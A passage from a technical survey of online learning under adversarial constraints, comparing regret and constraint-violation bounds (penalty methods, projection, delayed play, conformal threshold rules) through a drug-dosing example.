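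The benchmark can offset early violations with later slack, but the learner doesn't know whether that slack will come. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem by showing that the highest benchmark any learner can attain is the average of the best values of the stretches when the rounds are split in the least favourable way. In this game, the worst split puts all sensitive patients in one stretch, with a benefit of 0, and all tolerant patients in another, with a benefit of 1, so the attainable benchmark is at most 1/2 per patient.

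The 2009 theorem rules out achieving sublinear regret and sublinear violation together under adversarial constraints, but only when regret is measured against the benchmark that is safe on average. Some papers omit this condition when they summarise the theorem. Most later work compares the learner with the best action that is safe in every round, which in this game is a dose of 1/2 with an average benefit of 1/4.

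### A penalty that grows with past violation

Against this weaker benchmark, Sun and colleagues obtained regret of order √T and a final total violation of order T^(3/4), though safe rounds can still cancel unsafe ones in that total. In 2022, Guo and co-authors achieved the same rates for hard violation, but their algorithm must solve an optimisation problem in every round.

*Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) reduced the hard violation to order √T log T with a simpler method. The algorithm adds a penalty for violation to each loss and takes an ordinary gradient step on the sum. The penalty's weight grows exponentially with Q, the hard violation so far. Aggarwal's LEDGER uses a similar weight for noisy readings, but its balance can fall after safe rounds, whereas Q never falls.

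The proof uses the penalised loss f_t(x) + Φ′(Q_t) · max(0, g_t(x)), where Φ(Q) = e^(λQ) − 1, λ = 1/(2√T), and f_t and g_t are scaled so that their slopes are small.

1. Because Φ is convex, it grows in each round by at most the penalty that the learner incurs.
2. The benchmark is safe in every round, so it incurs no penalty. Φ(Q_T) plus the regret is therefore at most the regret on the penalised losses.
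3. The gradient method's regret on the penalised losses depends on how steep they are. It is at most √T + ½(Φ(Q_T) + 1).
4. Subtracting gives regret + ½Φ(Q_T) ≤ √T + ½.

Since Φ is never negative, the regret is at most √T + ½. With the scaled losses, the regret is also at least −T/2, so Φ(Q_T) is at most about T. Because Φ is exponential, Q_T is at most of order √T log T. Step 2 fails without common feasibility, because every benchmark would also incur penalties.

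With 10,000 patients and doses between 0 and 1, undoing the scaling gives a regret of at most 201 and a hard violation of at most about 3,700. The violation bound is below the trivial bound of 10,000, but it would still permit thousands of full overdoses.

The timing of the violation matters too. Sinha and Vaze's bound depends on the planned length of the run, T, even for its early rounds. In a run of a million rounds, a violation of order √T would allow about 1,000 full overdoses, ignoring constants and logarithms, and these could all fall among the first 1,000 patients. Sarkar and Sinha fix this by letting λ shrink over time. Their bound after t rounds is of order √t, apart from logarithms, so it would allow only about 32 full overdoses among the first 1,000 patients. Their algorithm also doesn't need to know T.

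### Staying within every limit seen so far

A penalty only discourages violations, but a learner with exact feedback could refuse any action that violates an earlier constraint. *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation* (Vaze and Sinha, 2025) studies an algorithm that takes a gradient step on the latest loss and then projects the result onto the set of actions that satisfy every constraint so far.

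In dosing, this learner never exceeds the lowest limit it has seen. A patient can get too much only if that patient's limit is a new low, and the overshoot is at most the difference between the old low and the new one. These differences add up to at most 1, so the hard violation is at most 1 for any sequence of limits, however long. The penalty method's violation can be much larger on the same sequences. Vaze and Sinha construct an example with one-dimensional actions in which it reaches order √T log T.

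Even this total of 1 may be a single full overdose, or a slight overdose for almost every patient if the limit falls by 0.0001 per round for 10,000 rounds.

The learner's caution also causes a loss, because after a single patient who tolerates nothing, it gives every later patient a dose of zero. Only dynamic regret measures this loss, since the best fixed dose that is safe for everyone is also zero. *Universal Dynamic Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (Supantha and Sinha, 2026) bounds dynamic regret together with violation, and Sarkar and Sinha give dynamic bounds that adapt to how far the benchmark moves.

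With several drugs, the set of permitted actions can shrink many times without becoming small, and the total violation is harder to bound. For two drugs, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, use the area and the perimeter of this set. Suppose a new constraint forces the learner to move its action by a distance p, and let w be the width of the old set along the line of the cut. The cut removes a triangle, so the area falls by at least pw/2. The perimeter falls by at least p²/(p + w). There are two cases:

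- If w is at most p, the perimeter falls by at least p/2. All moves of this kind therefore add up to at most twice the initial perimeter.
- If w is greater than p, the product of the two reductions is at least p³/4. Since neither the area nor the perimeter can fall below zero, the total of T such moves is at most of order T^(1/3).

When slopes and the diameter of the action set are at most 1, the theorem bounds the hard violation over 10,000 rounds by about 86. The regret is still of order √T.

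The same three authors conjectured that this algorithm's violation is constant in two dimensions, but disproved this a few months later. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) constructs a case in which the violation grows like T^((d−1)/(2d)) in d dimensions, or T^(1/4) for two drugs. The losses move the learner around the edge of a ball, and a new constraint excludes each point just as the learner reaches it. After each full circuit, the process continues on a slightly smaller ball. In two dimensions and 10,000 rounds, this produces about 1,000 unsafe rounds that each overshoot by about 0.005, ignoring constants.

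This lower bound applies only to the projection algorithm. For arbitrary algorithms with regret of order √T, the best lower bound Balasundaram and colleagues cite is of order √d, which doesn't grow with T.

Sarkar and Sinha (2026) proved in *A geometric approach to constrained online learning* that the algorithm's violation is at most of order √T in any dimension d. However, Sarkar and Chakrabartty report that the constant in that bound can grow faster than any power of d.

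### Playing one round late

Sarkar and Chakrabartty obtain the same rates with a much smaller constant in high dimensions. Their learner uses the delayed play described earlier: in round t it plays z_{t−1}, which satisfies all previous constraints, and then computes a point z_t that also satisfies the newest one. If G_g is the largest slope of the constraints, then

g_t(z_{t−1}) ≤ g_t(z_{t−1}) − g_t(z_t) ≤ G_g · ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖.

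The first inequality holds because z_t is safe under g_t. The extra loss from playing the older point has a similar bound, so the learner needs a sequence of points with low losses and little total movement.

In nested convex-body chasing, a chaser sees a sequence of shrinking convex sets and must stay inside each new set while moving as little as possible. The best known methods move at most ρ times as far as someone who knew all the sets in advance, where ρ is of order √(d log d) in d dimensions. For a single drug (d = 1), moving to the nearest permitted dose gives ρ = 1.

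A chaser ignores the losses, so it could stay at a point that is safe but useless. Sarkar and Chakrabartty therefore add a test:

1. The chaser proposes a point that satisfies all constraints so far.
2. The learner computes the lowest possible value, within the current permitted set, of all losses so far plus the term (λ/2)‖x − z_0‖².
3. If accepting the proposal keeps the total loss of the points z_1, …, z_t at or below this value, the learner accepts it.
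4. Otherwise, it moves to the action that attains the lowest value and restarts the chaser there.

The quadratic term keeps the restarts from causing too much movement. Suppose the learner restarts after n rounds at a distance D₀ from its previous restart point. Each of the chaser's points can have cost at most G_f·ρ·D₀ more than the new restart point, where G_f is the largest slope of the losses. The test fails only if these extra costs add up to more than λD₀²/2, so D₀ is less than 2G_f·ρ·n/λ. Over the whole run, the total movement is at most

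P = ρD + 2G_f·ρ²·T/λ,

where D is the diameter of the action set. The hard violation is at most G_g·P, and the regret is at most λD²/2 + G_f·P.

For one drug and 10,000 patients, setting λ to 200 bounds the regret by 201 and the hard violation by 101. Raising λ to 2,000 increases the regret bound to 1,011 and reduces the violation bound to 11. The violation bound never falls below G_g·ρD, however large λ is, so even very high regret does not guarantee that every round is safe. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha, 2025) had already established a similar trade-off between regret and violation, with regret of order √T + T^β and violation of order T^(1−β), ignoring logarithmic factors.

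If the losses are strongly convex, the learner can leave out the quadratic term, and both bounds grow only like log T. With all constants equal to 1, the violation bound for 10,000 rounds is about 33.

The table lists the growth rates for a regret of order √T. It leaves out constants, so the last column shows only how the rates compare.

| Result | Hard violation | Value for T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
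| Guo and co-authors | T^(3/4) | 1,000 |
| Sinha and Vaze | √T log T | 921 |
| Sarkar and Chakrabartty | √T | 100 |
| Balasundaram and colleagues, two dimensions | T^(1/3) | 22 |

At this length, √T log T is only slightly smaller than T^(3/4) because of the logarithm. Over 100 million rounds, T^(3/4) would be 1,000,000 and √T log T would be about 184,000.

### What a bound on the total implies for a single round

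A bound on hard violation limits the number of large overshoots. If the total violation is 100, at most 100/ε rounds can have an overshoot of ε or more. At most 1,000 of 10,000 patients can then have received at least 0.1 too much, but all 10,000 may have received 0.01 too much. The bound is therefore useful if harm begins only well above the limit, but it guarantees almost nothing if any overshoot is dangerous.

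If a learner plays only actions that satisfy every constraint seen so far, as the projection algorithm and delayed play both do, a round can be unsafe only if its constraint is new. If the constraint switches between ten functions, for example, at most ten rounds are unsafe, however many times it switches.

If some action satisfies every constraint, this gives at most K + 1 unsafe rounds for sequences with K switches, which Liu and colleagues treat as a separate class. It doesn't give a useful limit for their class of smooth changes, because a slowly drifting constraint may be new in every round.

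Kolev and colleagues prove a bound on the violation in each round when changes shrink like 1/t. The bound has a version with a much smaller constant if the actions stay within the original action set. For a dose between 0 and 1, the violation in round t is then at most 4/√t, or 0.04 by round 10,000.

### Competing with an action that is safe only on average

The 2009 theorem rules out matching the benchmark that is safe on average, but a learner may still be able to earn a fixed fraction of the benchmark's reward. Stradi and colleagues explain how for a learner that chooses among K actions at random. They assume that some random strategy satisfies every round's average constraint with a safety margin of at least ρ. Here ρ no longer denotes the chaser's factor.

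Suppose the learner follows the benchmark with probability ρ/(1 + ρ) and the strictly safe strategy otherwise. Constraint values are at most 1, so the expected value in any round is at most

ρ/(1 + ρ) · 1 − 1/(1 + ρ) · ρ = 0.

The mixture is therefore safe in every round by this measure. If rewards are never negative, it earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the benchmark's reward.

This fraction can be small. If dose limits alternate between 0.25 and 0.75, a dose of zero has a margin of 0.25, so the fraction is 20%. The best dose that is safe on average is 0.5, and 20% of its benefit is 0.1 per patient. But a dose of 0.25 would be safe for everyone. Any learner with low regret against the best always-safe strategy also achieves the fractional guarantee, because the mixture is always safe.

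*Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) proves a fractional guarantee for problems that combine budgets with other constraints. The algorithm violates the other constraints by an amount of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't need to know the safety margin. It never exceeds a budget, because it switches to an action that consumes nothing once less than one round's maximum consumption remains. It can do this because a budget is a known limit on a total, so it can tell when the limit is near, which it couldn't do with an unknown limit on each dose.

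Stradi and colleagues' algorithms compete with the full benchmark, but their bounds grow with C, the total distance between each round's average constraint and the best fixed reference. If the learner sees the constraint values of all actions after each round, regret and violation are of order √T + C, ignoring logarithmic factors and a dependence on the margin. If 50 of 10,000 patients tolerate much less than the others, C is about 50. In the game with sensitive and tolerant patients, C grows in proportion to T, and the bounds become useless, as the 2009 theorem requires.

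The algorithm estimates each action's average constraint value from past rounds, subtracts an allowance for noise, and considers every strategy that may satisfy the constraint. Unlike the cautious sets in earlier sections, this set includes doubtful strategies to avoid excluding the benchmark, so some rounds will be unsafe.

For 10,000 rounds, two actions and a failure probability of 1%, the violation bound is about 6,100 even if C is zero. The regret bound exceeds 10,000, so the theorem is informative only for much longer runs.

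When the learner sees only the value of the action it chose, the regret bound rises to order √T + C√T. This version first plays every action about √T times, whether it is safe or not. With 10,000 patients and five possible doses, 100 of the first 500 patients get each dose, including the highest.

If the learner knows a budget C for the total change, it can widen its error ranges to account for it. It adds C/N + C/T to the error range for an average of N readings, and the violation is again of order √T + C. Stradi and colleagues note that essentially the same treatment of constraints works in reinforcement learning, where an action also affects later situations. In an earlier paper, Stradi and others prove bounds of order √T + C in that setting without knowing the budget, but there C also includes changes in the losses. In either case, the budget limits only the total change, all of which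 could occur in a single round.

### Limiting the share of unsafe rounds

Hard violation measures the size of the overshoots. In some applications, the number of failures matters more. A learner can limit the fraction of rounds that fail with online conformal prediction, which adjusts a threshold after each round depending on whether an error occurred.

One rule of this type for dosing keeps a threshold θ, which starts at zero. Each round it gives a dose of θ, or zero if θ is negative. After a safe round, θ rises by 0.0005, up to 1. After an unsafe round, it falls by 0.0495. One unsafe round therefore cancels 99 safe ones, which corresponds to a target rate of 1% unsafe rounds.

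The proof only requires counting these steps. A dose of zero is always safe, so θ can't fall once it is zero or negative, and it never drops below −0.0495. The total of all falls can therefore exceed the total of all rises by at most 0.0495. Over 10,000 patients, this allows at most 100 unsafe rounds. The proof assumes no relation between the limits of different rounds, so an adversary may choose them in any way, even after seeing the dose.

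The rule does not control when the failures happen. If θ has reached 1 and the limit then drops to zero permanently, the next 21 patients all receive an overdose. Even if the limit stays at 0.6, the learner repeatedly raises the dose above 0.6, so about one patient in a hundred gets slightly too much, indefinitely.

The guarantee depends on a fallback that is safe under every constraint. In the earlier example where a coin flip decides whether a patient needs a low or a high dose, there is no such fallback, and no threshold rule can reach 1%.

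The similar guarantee in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* also covers noisy readings. It then holds with a chosen probability if the learner knows a bound on how often large errors occur. But the paper assumes one fixed function and a known set of actions that are safe under it. Those actions could become unsafe if the function changed, so the guarantee does not automatically carry over to a changing constraint. For arbitrary sequences, Gibbs and colleagues prove a limit on the share of errors that escape review when a person can check an AI system's decisions. The check serves as the fallback because they assume that the person is always right.

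A bound on the share of unsafe rounds and a bound on hard violation can favour different learners. If the dose limit falls by 0.0001 per round from 1 to 0, a learner that always gives a dose equal to the lowest limit so far is unsafe in almost every one of the 10,000 rounds, while the threshold rule is unsafe in at most 100. If the limit stays at 0.6, the first learner is unsafe at most once, while the threshold rule keeps causing overdoses for as long as it runs.
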